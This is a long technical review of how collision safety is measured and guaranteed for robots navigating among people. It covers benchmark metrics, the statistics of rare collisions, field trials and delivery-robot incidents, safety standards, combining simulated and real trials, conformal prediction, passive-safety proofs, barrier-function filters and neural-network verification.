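Of the 85 papers, 53 used numerical measures to compare their algorithm with someone else's. Another 17 gave measurements without such a comparison, and 15 gave no numerical results on navigation. The papers used 33 different measures, even after the reviewers merged similar ones. The most common were success, travel time, collisions and path length. Among social measures, the most common were the minimum distance to people, two measures of personal space and an estimated collision risk. Just over half of the papers that used any measure gave no reason for their choice.

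Of the 26 papers in the review that claimed their algorithm outperformed the ones it was tested against, 22 based the claim on at most two measures or at most two competing algorithms. Three papers made claims that did not follow from their evidence. Most of the competing algorithms were old, and only one dated from 2020 or later.

Chhetri and colleagues recorded each paper's measures, competing algorithms, surveys and conclusions, but not its simulator, number of episodes or statistical tests. Their results therefore cannot show how many of the 26 claims would pass a significance test. They also treated all collision rates as one measure, although SocNavBench and SONG count different events as collisions.

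*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* recommends choosing scenarios by starting with recordings of robots in use and looking for problems that are frequent or especially dangerous. A scenario combines a place, a robot task and a type of human behavior, such as a frontal approach in a narrow hallway. Software should be able to find a good scenario reliably in the recordings, and a laboratory should be able to reproduce it. A benchmark should also state how often each scenario occurs in its tests and whether the tests include corner cases, such as erratic or uncooperative people.

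To estimate the probability of a collision in a building, a tester would need to know how often each scenario occurs there. The main benchmarks do not provide these frequencies. SocNavBench's episodes are hand-picked, CrowdBot's fill a grid, and SONG's are divided equally among four types of route.

The researchers separate ratings by people from metrics that software computes, and scores for a single moment from scores for a whole trip. They consider whole-trip scores the most suitable for benchmarks, because some moments matter much more than others. An average over every moment of a trip would almost hide a collision that lasted a fifth of a second. They consider ratings by people arguably the best measure of social behaviour, but these ratings are expensive to collect and vary a lot in small studies.

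### Comfort and collision risk are different quantities

Two studies from 2025 compared computed measures with people's opinions. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) showed people top-down videos of robot trips, most of them simulated, and described each robot's job. The viewers rated each trip from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". After removing inconsistent raters, the researchers had 4,402 rated trips from 22 people. They trained a neural network to predict the ratings and tested it on trips not used in training.

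| Measure | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Collisions with people | −0.385 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.366 |
| Minimum distance to people | 0.009 |
| Trained network | 0.797 |

Squaring the first correlation shows that collisions with people account for only about 15% of the variation in ratings. The raters did care about collisions, since removing all collision data from the network's inputs made its predictions much worse. But many trips without a collision also differed in quality. The near-zero correlation for distance is partly due to the method, since a rank correlation gives 0.397. Raters probably objected to a robot that came very close but didn't care whether it was 3 metres away or 5.

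The network's scores also depend on the robot's job, even though the job doesn't change the physical chance of hitting someone on a given path at a given speed. For a robot looking for a fire extinguisher during a fire, the network scored the slowest trips close to zero. For a robot carrying samples of a deadly virus, it gave lower scores to fast trips and close passes.

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, asked 70 people to rate animations of 24 trips by a real robot for qualities such as friendliness and smoothness. They sorted the trips into two groups by these ratings, and again by 11 computed measures, none of which counts collisions. With all 11 measures, the two groupings matched no better than chance, scoring −0.04 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. The best subset of measures scored 0.54, but the researchers found it by trying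 all 2,047 possible subsets on the same 24 trips, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

People's opinions of a robot also depend on whether they interact with it or watch a video. In a study by Tsoi and Vázquez, 62 people controlled a character who interacted with a simulated robot, and another 62 watched videos of those interactions. The viewers gave the robot a median competence score of 3.83, compared with 3 from those who had interacted with it. The two groups' discomfort ratings did not differ significantly.

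Comfort matters for its own sake, but you cannot detect rare collisions from an average comfort score. Suppose trips without a collision are rated 0.8 out of 1 on average, and trips with a collision are rated 0. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a collision, the average rating falls by 0.00008, which is far too little to detect with a survey.

### Ranking policies and certifying one

Benchmarks are still useful because they let engineers compare policies on identical crowds, repeat the test after every software change, and include behaviour too dangerous to stage with people.

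Even a small benchmark will usually detect a policy that collides often. A policy that collides on 10% of trips has only a 3% chance of completing 33 random episodes without a collision, and one that collides on 1% of trips has a 0.7% chance of completing 500 without one. A bad result is therefore a good reason to keep a robot away from people, unless most of the collisions are simulated people walking into a stopped robot.

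A simulator does not need to be as accurate to show which of two policies is better as it does to show that either is safe. For example, a simulator that doubled every policy's collision rate would still rank the policies correctly. In practice, changing a simulator affects some policies more than others. Hurried pedestrians reversed some rankings in *PopNavShift*, and the ban on leaving the square in Bounded CrowdNav widened the gap between two policies.

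The ranking of ORCA and CADRL also reversed between benchmarks. ORCA collided more often than CADRL in CrowdNav when the robot was invisible to people, but less often than SA-CADRL in SocNavBench, where people also ignored the robot. The CADRL versions, crowds and ORCA settings all differed. In SocNavBench, Biswas and colleagues set ORCA to take full responsibility for avoiding people instead of half, which probably explains part of its better result. For reasons like this, Chhetri and colleagues recommend that papers state the exact algorithm and settings.

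Some published rankings are also too uncertain to rely on. The SONG paper concludes that NoMaD consistently outperforms NavDP and SocialNav, and attributes this to NoMaD's training on real-world data. But NoMaD succeeded in 43 of the 200 easy episodes and SocialNav in 38, a difference that could easily be chance. NoMaD and NavDP each succeeded in 3% of the hard episodes. NoMaD also received a picture of its destination, while the others received coordinates. All four policies failed in more than three-quarters of the easy episodes.

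Very safe policies are harder to rank than to certify. Suppose one policy collides on 1 trip in 10,000 and another on 1 in 20,000. Telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power would take about 470,000 episodes per policy. Showing that either policy's collision probability in the simulator is below 1 in 1,000 takes only 3,000 episodes without a collision. A hospital doesn't need to know which policy is better if that limit is strict enough for its purposes.

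## What do trials with real people and safety standards add?

Even a strict bound from a benchmark applies only to simulated people. Trials with real people avoid this weakness, but every trip needs a physical robot and someone to supervise it, so most trials are small.

### Demonstrations, laboratory studies and field studies

Many papers on crowd navigation end with a demonstration in which the policy runs a real robot for a few trips. Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, tested their planner in simulation and on recordings of pedestrians, then ran it among real people on a four-legged robot that used only its onboard sensors and computer. A demonstration can expose serious faults, such as the wide turns that sent Liu and colleagues' robot into a wall, but it is far too short to measure how often rare collisions happen.

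In a laboratory study, volunteers walk through a controlled space, so researchers can repeat an encounter with several robot controllers. *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (Paez-Granados, He and colleagues, 2022) mentions a laboratory study at densities of up to half a person per square metre. It measured "virtual collisions", meaning intrusions into a boundary around the robot. Such studies can have very few runs per condition, such as the five in *RESONATE*.

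A field study puts the robot among people going about their own business. Paez-Granados and colleagues took a powered standing wheelchair, with a rider on board, through two street markets in Lausanne. They recorded 95 trips at a farmers' market, about 5 kilometres in all, and 15 at a Christmas market where the density came close to one person per square metre. They divided the trips among three control methods and used 16, 20 and 16 of them in the main comparison. After 16 trips without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is still 17%. The comparison also included only trips that ended within 3 metres of the goal, which could exclude trips cut short by a collision. These trips would therefore be a poor basis for estimating a collision rate even if there were thousands of them.

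The wheelchair's designers expected some contact. Its bumper measures force, and the controller lets the wheelchair slide along whatever it touches while limiting the pressure. The researchers argue that a machine less agile than a pedestrian cannot always avoid contact, and that people may stumble over a robot that freezes.

The best-known large field study is *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), in which Trautman and colleagues drove a robot through a university cafeteria 488 times with several planners. A planner that did not expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. Even if all 488 runs had used a single planner and none had ended in a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate would be about 0.6%, the same as for a typical simulated benchmark.

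Museum robots had much longer contact with the public. RHINO in Bonn (1997) and MINERVA in Washington (1998) worked among visitors for several weeks and handled thousands of tour requests, according to Mavrogiannis and colleagues. Both robots treated people as obstacles that never react. Sun and colleagues note that the designers of a later tour guide robot limited its speed to avoid constant emergency stops. A good record in a museum may therefore come more from slow driving than from skill with crowds, and it would not carry over to a faster robot.

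### What real streets reveal

In March 2026, two delivery robots drove into glass bus shelters in Chicago within three days. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Serve Robotics said that three sensors on its robot, which are meant to catch one another's mistakes, had failed at the same time. Clean glass is hard for many sensors to detect, and Butler and Finelli had warned against assuming that failures are independent. The roboticist Vijay Kumar added that winter dirt and snow make the glass easier to see and that rain can make it transparent again.

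Coco Robotics, which operated the other robot, blamed dim light and a remote operator who chose to steer through the shelter. CrowdNav could not have produced either crash, because its robots receive exact positions and have no remote operators. A photorealistic simulator could include a glass shelter, but a designer would have to think of it and model the reflections correctly.

A crash in Tallinn on 26 October 2026 also began with a perception error. A Starship Technologies robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that standing passengers fell and up to nine people were injured. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Starship's head of operations blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights. The robot touched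 the bus but none of the injured passengers, so a benchmark that counts contacts with people would record no collision.

Real trials also show how people treat a robot when nobody has told them what to do. Museum visitors approached RHINO and MINERVA out of interest, and people blocked Liu, Hong and colleagues' robot on purpose. City records cited in Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* list three Serve robots that somebody "flipped" in December 2025, one during a delivery.

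### Fleet distances and reported injuries

Delivery companies now have far more real-world experience than any research trial.

| Fleet | Period | Distance or deliveries | Published record of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship, worldwide | To April 2026 | 22 million km, 10 million deliveries | No collision or injury count in the announcement |
| Coco, all cities | To March 2026 | More than 1 million miles | The company called the shelter crash its first with "a structure like this" |
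| Coco and Serve, Chicago | 2025 | Nearly 30,000 miles | "Just a handful" of safety incidents |

The Starship figures come from Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), which also reports about 200 million road crossings. Going by the company's yearly totals, its robots travelled about 6 million kilometres and made 2.5 million deliveries in 2025. At more than 125,000 crossings a day, a once-in-10-million-crossings error would happen about every 80 days.

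Reports of injuries come mostly from lawsuits and the press. A Chicago man said he needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. The company said he had walked away without visible marks, though it later processed a claim. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman sued Starship in July 2026, alleging that a robot had knocked her down in 2023 while she was working in a parking garage at Arizona State University. A police report described in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered Promo Codes to Apologize* may concern the same event. A New Jersey cyclist also says a delivery robot hit him (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*).

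These sources don't provide enough information to calculate an injury rate. Starship's announcement gives the distance travelled but not the number of injuries, and the lawsuits describe injuries but don't give a distance. The Chicago figures include both, but the count is only "a handful". If that meant five incidents, the rate would be one per 6,000 miles, with a 95% interval from about one per 2,600 to one per 18,500. Coco's claim that an accident was the first of its kind has another weakness, because almost any accident would qualify if the category were defined narrowly enough.

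Incomplete reporting also weakens a bound. If each collision is recorded with probability s, n trips without a recorded collision give an upper bound of about 3/(sn). If one collision in ten is recorded, the bound is ten times as high as it would be with complete reporting.

With complete records, a fleet could quickly produce a useful bound on the probability of a collision. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that 125 Avride robots made nearly 235,000 deliveries at Ohio State University in the 2025–2026 academic year, typically about 1,500 a day. At that pace, 20 days without a collision would rule out a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 per delivery. But those trips put the public at risk before the bound is known, a problem Kalra and Paddock raised about self-driving cars.

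### Combining real and simulated trips

A few real trips can correct a large simulation. The tester recreates each real trip in the simulator, with the same layout and starting positions, and compares the two outcomes. Let F be 1 if an event happens on a real trip and 0 if it does not, and let G be the same for the simulated copy. With n matched trips and N further simulated ones, the estimate of the real rate is

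(1/N) × Σ Gⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

The first term is the simulated rate, and the second is the average real-minus-simulated difference, which corrects for a simulator that is consistently too optimistic. The estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is, as long as both sets of trips are random draws from the conditions in which the robot will work.

Statisticians call G a control variate. Its value depends on r, the correlation between real and simulated outcomes on matched trips. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated terms by a coefficient fitted to the data. With abundant simulation and the best coefficient, the variance of the estimate is

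(1 − r²) × Var(F)/n

which is 1 − r² times the variance from the real trips alone. For r = 0.8, the factor is 0.36, so 100 matched trips are worth about 278 unmatched ones. Without the coefficient, and with equal variances for F and G, the factor is 2(1 − r), or 0.4. This simpler version does more harm than good when r is below 0.5.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a robot passes within 50 centimetres of someone. It does so on 30 of 100 real trips and on 26 of the simulated copies of those trips. On 24 trips it happens in both the real trip and its copy, so the correlation is about 0.8. In a large simulation, the rate is 24%. Adding the 4-point difference between the real trips and their copies gives a simple estimate of 28%, which the fitted coefficient changes only slightly. The standard error falls from 4.6 percentage points with the real trips alone to 2.7 with the simulations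 included.

In tests on real machines, adding simulation sometimes made estimates much more precise and sometimes barely helped. When Luo and colleagues estimated a car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections, simulation reduced the variance by 82.9%, so 138 real drives gave as much precision as 807 would have without it. For a four-legged robot's speed errors, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the variance hardly changed. Using 50 of the 200 matched trials to train a correction raised the correlation to 0.62, but this left fewer trials for the estimate, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

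Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied a similar method to robot arms picking up toy kitchen items. The method reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20% to 25% when the correlation was 0.59 or 0.72, and did not reduce it when the correlation was about zero. They warn that the intervals in *Sim2Val* can miss the true value too often in small samples, because the method estimates its own variance. Their version gives intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

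Matching simulated trials to real ones is harder with pedestrians than with toy kitchen items. If a collision depends entirely on choices that people make after the trip begins, the outcomes of a real trip and its simulated copy will be independent. Their correlation will then be zero, even if a perfect simulator gets the overall collision rate exactly right.

In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) remove the need for matched trips. They train a neural network to predict real outcomes from simulations, records of older policies and data from other places. They then use its predictions in place of G and correct its errors with a separate set of real trials. The method reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in tests on driving and robot arms.

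### Why this fails for rare collisions

All these methods use real trips on which the event happened to estimate how far the simulator can be trusted. If no matched real trip ends in a collision, every F is zero, and the data cannot show whether the simulator would have predicted a collision.

Suppose the true collision probability is 1 in 1,000 and the simulator's is 1 in 10,000. A test with 500 matched trips has a better than even chance of producing no collisions, real or simulated. If that happens, the average difference between real and simulated outcomes is zero, and the combined estimate is the simulator's 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true value. The calculated standard error is tiny because the real and simulated outcomes are the same on every matched trip.

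A tester can still obtain a valid upper bound on the real collision probability by adding the simulated collision probability to the probability of a trip on which the robot collides in reality but not in the simulator. After 500 matched trips without such a disagreement, the upper bound on the second probability is 0.6%. The total is therefore no lower than the bound from 500 real trips alone, however many simulations the tester adds.

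*Sim2Val* covers averages and leaves tail risks to future work. A tester could use its method to estimate the average closest distance, but turning that into a collision probability would require the doubtful extrapolation from near misses.

### What the standards require

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people. A draft revision widens it to service robots in general. The manufacturer lists the hazards, assesses each risk and reduces it, first through design (a lower top speed, for example), then through protective devices such as an emergency stop, and finally through warnings and instructions. The standard also sets reliability levels for safety functions. At performance level d, a function fails dangerously once every 1 million to 10 million hours on average. This figure covers faults such as a broken relay, but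 not a stop function that works as designed while relying on a sensor that cannot detect clean glass.

ISO 21448 (2022) addresses the second kind of hazard, in which nothing has broken. It applies to road vehicles, but robot makers can borrow the method. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the known hazards by improving the design or restricting how the system is used, and they search for unknown ones with varied tests. For example, a running child is an unknown hazard for a policy tested only in CrowdNav++.

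UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, covers autonomous products that work without human supervision, mainly vehicles. Koopman, who described the two cars with different kinds of surprises, led its drafting. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists topics the argument must address but leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.

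| Standard | Role of simulation | Required collision probability | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Can inform the risk assessment; verification relies mainly on inspection, measurement and practical tests | None | Mainly instructions for safe use and maintenance |
| ISO 21448 | One way to test known scenarios and search for unknown ones, if the developer justifies the model | None fixed; the developer sets acceptance criteria | The developer watches for new hazards and responds |
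| UL 4600 | Evidence in the safety case, if the developer also defends the simulator's accuracy | None fixed; the developer defines and defends acceptable risk | Measurements test whether the safety case's claims still hold |

A manufacturer could therefore comply with any of the three without showing that collisions are rarer than a universal limit. This flexibility is sensible, because a light robot that brushes a sleeve and a heavy one that knocks someone down need different limits. But a hospital cannot tell from compliance alone how often to expect a collision.

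### A safety case with numbers

If a hospital allows at most one collision in 10,000 trips, the safety case could assign half of this allowance to situations that the simulator represents and half to those it leaves out. For the first half, the tester would need 60,000 simulated episodes without a collision, plus an argument that the simulated crowd is at least as hard to navigate as the real one.

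For the second half of the limit, the hospital might show from its records that situations outside the simulator occur on at most 1 trip in 100. To stay within that half, the robot must then collide on at most 1 in 200 of those trips. Six hundred staged trials without a collision could support a rate that low, whereas supporting the whole limit directly would take 30,000 ordinary real trips without one. Real trials are most useful here because staff can concentrate them on the situations that simulation handles worst. However, the staged situations must resemble the recorded ones in kind and frequency, and some recorded situations are too dangerous to stage with people.

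The argument now depends on three statistical bounds. If each holds with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all three hold is only 85%. Raising that to 95% requires about 98.3% confidence in each bound, which takes roughly a third more clean trials.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once the robot is at work, staff can check the claims that had the weakest support from testing. If the safety case assumed that 1 trip in 100 would involve a situation not represented in testing, and staff find from the records that 3 in 100 do, the safety case has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. UL 4600 calls such measurements safety performance indicators.

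Counting only injuries is a slow way to detect a collision problem. Suppose a fleet makes 1,500 deliveries a day and collides with someone once in 1,000 deliveries, and one collision in 100 causes an injury. The first injury would come after about 67 days on average, after about 100 collisions. Operators who count every contact would notice the problem within days. Chicago requires companies to report injuries as a condition of their permits, according to CBS News. A rule limited to injuries could miss most collisions.

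Monitoring also leads to changes in the system. Serve made its robots slow down near bus shelters after the Chicago crash. Starship sent its robots around the Tallinn junction during its investigation, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Both changes probably reduce the risk, but the earlier trips used a different version of the system or different routes. If each major update restarts the count, as retraining does, a fleet making 1,500 deliveries a day would need about five and a half years without an update or a collision to show that its collision rate is below 1 in a million deliveries.

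## Can a mathematical guarantee take the place of sampling?

A mathematical proof could avoid such long waits, because it covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has tested. Researchers have proved several kinds of guarantee for robots that move among people. These differ in what is guaranteed and in the assumptions about how people move, what the robot can sense and how quickly it can stop.

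### Error bands around predicted paths

Many planners predict where each person will walk and steer the robot around the predicted path. Conformal prediction adds an error band to the prediction and sets its width from past errors. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used it in four steps:

1. Train a predictor on some recorded paths and set aside k others for calibration.
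2. Predict each calibration path and measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. If δ is the permitted probability of a miss, take the error at rank (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the radius of the band.
4. Plan a route that keeps the robot a safe distance outside every band.

With 19 calibration errors and a δ of 5%, the rank is 19, so the radius is the largest of the 19 errors. If a 20th error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so it exceeds the radius at most 5% of the time. The argument works for any predictor, however bad, because a worse predictor produces wider bands. It requires the errors to be exchangeable, which means every ordering of the past and future errors is equally likely.

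A band of this kind covers one moment, so to cover T time steps, Lindemann and colleagues allowed a miss probability of only δ/T at each. They tested this on simulated ORCA pedestrians, with 2,000 calibration paths and a 95% guarantee over 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. In 498 of 500 test cases, everyone stayed inside their bands throughout. In a second test, a simulated car crossed a junction among four pedestrians and broke its distance limit in 1 of 100 runs. The planner's equations did not quite match the simulated car, so the researchers let the planner relax the limit when it could not find a plan, an exception the proof does not cover.

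A 95% guarantee is weak for events as rare as collisions. Even if it covered a whole trip, a robot making 200 trips a day could have 10 trips a day on which someone left their band. Leaving the band does not always lead to a collision, since the person may be walking away from the robot, but the guarantee does not distinguish harmless departures from dangerous ones.

A miss probability of 1 in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration errors. With fewer, the rank in step 3 is higher than k, and the formula gives an infinite radius. Dividing the probability over 20 time steps raises the requirement to about 20 million paths, though a tester can avoid this by scoring each path by its largest error. The 121,000 pedestrian tracks that Wang and colleagues extracted from city videos could support a miss probability of about 1 in 121,000 at best.

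A million calibration paths would still not certify the limit, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets a tester might have collected. With any one set of a million, there is a 37% chance that the true miss probability is above 1 in a million. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3 million paths, which matches the rule of three.

### Bands that adapt

Prediction errors change when people start to hurry or the corridor fills up, so newer methods adjust the band while the robot is driving. In the version Yao and colleagues used, the radius grows by γ(1 − α) after each miss and shrinks by γα after each prediction that falls inside the band, where α is the target miss rate and γ sets the speed of adjustment. If α is 5% and γ is 10 centimetres, a miss widens the band by 9.5 centimetres and a hit narrows it by half a centimetre. One miss and 19 hits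 cancel out, so the band settles where about 5% of predictions miss. Yao and colleagues run several such bands with different adjustment speeds and favour those that have recently fitted best.

Adaptive bands do not need exchangeable errors. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a planner that checks whether new errors still resemble the calibration errors and switches to an adaptive band if they do not. The guarantee then covers only the average over a long period. *CoCoNav* (2026) adapts its bands with a method borrowed from industrial control and likewise bounds the long-run share of misses.

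A low average miss rate can still include the misses that matter most. A robot could predict correctly for an hour in a quiet corridor and then miss ten times in a row when a child starts running, because the band widens only after a prediction has failed. At four updates a second, a target of 1 miss in a million allows an average of one miss in almost three days.

The guarantee also applies only to the bands, not to the robot's behaviour. Yao and colleagues feed the bands to a learned policy and penalize it in training for entering them, but nothing forces it to stay out, and it still collided in their tests. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* also caps the size of its bands, so a large enough error will fall outside them whatever the robot has learned from earlier errors.

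### When the robot changes how people walk

Lindemann and colleagues state that their proof assumes the robot's movements do not change how people walk. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives cautiously, but acknowledge that it fails when a robot comes too close to someone.

A planner that uses error bands makes this problem worse. The width of the bands determines the robot's route, the route affects how people walk, and how people walk determines the errors from which the bands should have been calculated. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an "endogenous distribution shift" because the robot itself causes it. Errors recorded before the robot changed its route are then no longer exchangeable with those that follow.

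In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches. The predictor ignored this reaction. Bands calibrated without the car's influence had a radius of about 54 centimetres and should have contained the pedestrian's path 90% of the time, but almost never did. Leaving the band was not necessarily dangerous, because the pedestrian was moving away from the car. A pedestrian who walked up to the car out of curiosity would also invalidate the bands, and that would be more dangerous.

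They fix this by changing the robot's plan in small stages. After each stage, they run the new plan 1,000 times, measure the errors again, and add a margin for the largest change in people's movement that the next plan could cause. The bands then met the 90% target, and their radius settled near 78 centimetres. The margin depends on an assumed limit on how much a person's path can change when the robot's commands change slightly. Real people can exceed this limit, since a small change in a robot's speed may decide whether someone crosses in front of it or waits.

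In its published form, the repair is also impractical for very rare events. Its formula subtracts √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) from the permitted miss probability, where N is the number of runs and 1 − β is the confidence. For a miss probability of 1 in a million at 95% confidence, each stage needs at least 1.5 trillion runs. A sharper inequality would reduce this to about 3 million.

### Stopping before contact

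A different approach makes no prediction and assumes only that people cannot exceed a certain speed. It starts from the fact that a robot never collides if it never enters an inevitable collision state, in which it will hit something whatever it does next. For example, a robot that needs 45 centimetres to stop is in such a state if it is driving at a wall 40 centimetres away and has no room to turn.

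No robot moving among people can be guaranteed never to be in a collision, because someone who moves faster than the robot can always run into it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore prove weaker properties in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. The most widely useful is passive safety, which means that the robot can be in a collision only when it is stationary.

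To be passively safe, the robot must start braking while the gap to the nearest person is still larger than the distance that both can cover before it stops. If the robot holds its speed until it brakes, the required gap is

ε(v + V) + v²/(2b) + Vv/b

where v is the robot's speed, V the highest speed of any person, b the robot's braking deceleration, and ε the longest delay before it reacts. Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and reacts within 0.2 seconds, and nobody walks faster than 1.5 metres per second. The robot takes 0.7 seconds to stop, in which it covers 45 centimetres and a person walking straight at it covers 105. The required gap is therefore 1.5 metres.

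| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 1.50 m |
| People may run at 3 m/s | 2.55 m |
| Brakes are half as strong | 2.50 m |
| Reaction takes up to 0.5 s | 2.25 m |
| Robot drives at 0.5 m/s | 0.84 m |

If the robot relies on the 1.5-metre gap and someone runs at it at 3 metres per second, they will collide about 0.4 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at 0.63 metres per second. The collision is worse if the sensor misses the person, because the robot then does not brake.

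Passive safety also allows a robot to stop somewhere dangerous, such as just behind a blind corner. Mitsch and colleagues' stronger property, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave other people enough room to stop too. If a person needs half a second to notice the robot and then slows at 2 metres per second squared, the required gap grows by 1.31 metres, to 2.81 metres.

Neither property guarantees a low collision rate in a benchmark. Malmir and colleagues' robot collided more often when it stopped earlier, because the simulated people kept walking into it.

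### Proofs that cover every speed

The stopping calculation above is for a straight approach, but a real robot steers along curves and makes new decisions many times a second. Mitsch and colleagues proved that the rule is still sufficient. They modelled the robot and the people as a hybrid system, which combines separate decisions (brake, stay still or accelerate along a new curve) with continuous motion described by differential equations. In the model, a person can choose any direction and any speed up to V at every decision.

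The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that stays true however long the system runs. For passive safety, the invariant is that whenever the robot is moving, the gap exceeds v²/(2b) + Vv/b, which is 1 metre in the example. Mitsch and colleagues showed that the invariant holds at the start, when the robot is at rest, and that no permitted combination of decisions and movements can break it. They checked the reasoning with a program called KeYmaera. Because v, V, b and ε are symbols in the proof, the result holds for every value they could take, which is more cases than testing could ever cover.

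Further versions allow for errors in the robot's sensors and motors, as long as these stay within known limits. Another version, passive orientation safety, covers robots that cannot see in all directions. Under this version, the robot is not held responsible for collisions with people it could not see, provided it stayed cautiously inside the area it could observe.

Mitsch and colleagues say that a proof cannot show whether its model is realistic. The robot's software also has to match the model. Mitsch and colleagues based their models on a planner called the dynamic window approach. Other researchers had already proved that a C program implements this planner correctly, but they treated the robot's physical motion only informally.

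### Filtering a learned policy

A proof about a planner guarantees little about a neural network that chooses the robot's movements directly, but engineers can put a small, provable filter between the network and the motors. The filter can use a control barrier function, whose value h is positive when the robot is safe. In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' version, h is the distance to another agent's predicted position, minus both the distance that counts as a collision and the radius of the error band.

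At each step, the filter chooses the command closest to the network's that keeps the next value of h at or above (1 − γ) times the current one. Suppose the margin h is 1 metre, γ is 0.2 and each step lasts a quarter of a second. The margin after the step must be at least 80 centimetres, so a robot heading straight for a stationary person can move at most 20 centimetres, and the filter slows it from 1 metre per second to 0.8. At the next step the limit is 0.64 metres per second, and the margin keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

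This guarantee doesn't depend on the network, so a manufacturer could retrain the policy without repeating the proof, whereas a count of clean episodes would have to restart from zero. However, the filter needs a command that satisfies the condition for everyone nearby, and there may be none if people surround the robot or it is already going too fast to brake in time. The predicted positions must also be accurate to within the error band, so any weakness in the band also weakens the guarantee.

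Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested such a filter on a simulated quadcopter flying among five others. No test flight ended in a collision, even with bands that did not account for the quadcopter's influence on the others. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The cooperative crowd hid the difference between the methods, as it did for the blind robot among ORCA pedestrians.

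### Verifying the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove directly that the network's output has a required property for every input in a chosen range. For example, they might try to prove that the commanded speed is below 0.2 metres per second in every situation with a person less than 50 centimetres ahead. A verification program then tries to prove the property or find an input that violates it.

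The simplest method carries ranges of values through the network. If a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 0.5 and 1 and y between 0 and 0.4, its output must be between 0.6 and 2. Repeating this for every neuron gives limits on the final command, but the limits become looser with each layer and may be too loose to prove anything. Exact methods split the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. A network with 100 neurons that can each be active or inactive has up to about 10^30 cases, although good programs rule out most of them in groups.

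This kind of check could expose faults that sampling misses, such as the failure of Zhang and colleagues' variant policy when a 17th person appeared. It would catch that failure only if the engineer included 17 people in the input range. The check is harder to apply to a robot that steers by camera, because nobody can write a formula for all the images that contain a person.

To rule out collisions over a whole trip, rather than verify a single command, the program must combine the network with equations for how the robot and the people move, then compute every position they could reach at each step. This requires the same assumptions about speed, sensing and braking as the other methods.

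| Method | People's movement | Sensing | Braking and control | If an assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Errors exchangeable with past ones | Detects everyone as reliably as in calibration | The robot can follow its plan | The miss rate can be far above its target |
| Adaptive bands | No fixed pattern or top speed | True positions arrive soon after each prediction | None for the bands themselves | Bands adjust to the wrong errors |
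| Proof of passive safety | Never faster than V | Detects everyone within the required gap | Decelerates at b or more, within ε | The robot can hit someone while moving |
| Control barrier function | Stays within the error band | Knows the distance to everyone nearby | A safe command always exists | The filter allows a dangerous command or finds no safe one |
| Network verification | Only what the input range includes | Inputs are correct and within the range | The robot carries out the command | The proved property does not apply |

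### The price of assuming the worst

The most common objection to worst-case guarantees is that they make a robot freeze in a dense crowd. If a planner treats each person as moving independently, the area where that person might be grows with every second the planner looks ahead, which Mavrogiannis and colleagues call an "uncertainty explosion". Lindemann and colleagues met this problem at their simulated junction, where their planner found no safe plan for the whole crossing, so it looked only five seconds ahead and replanned as it went.

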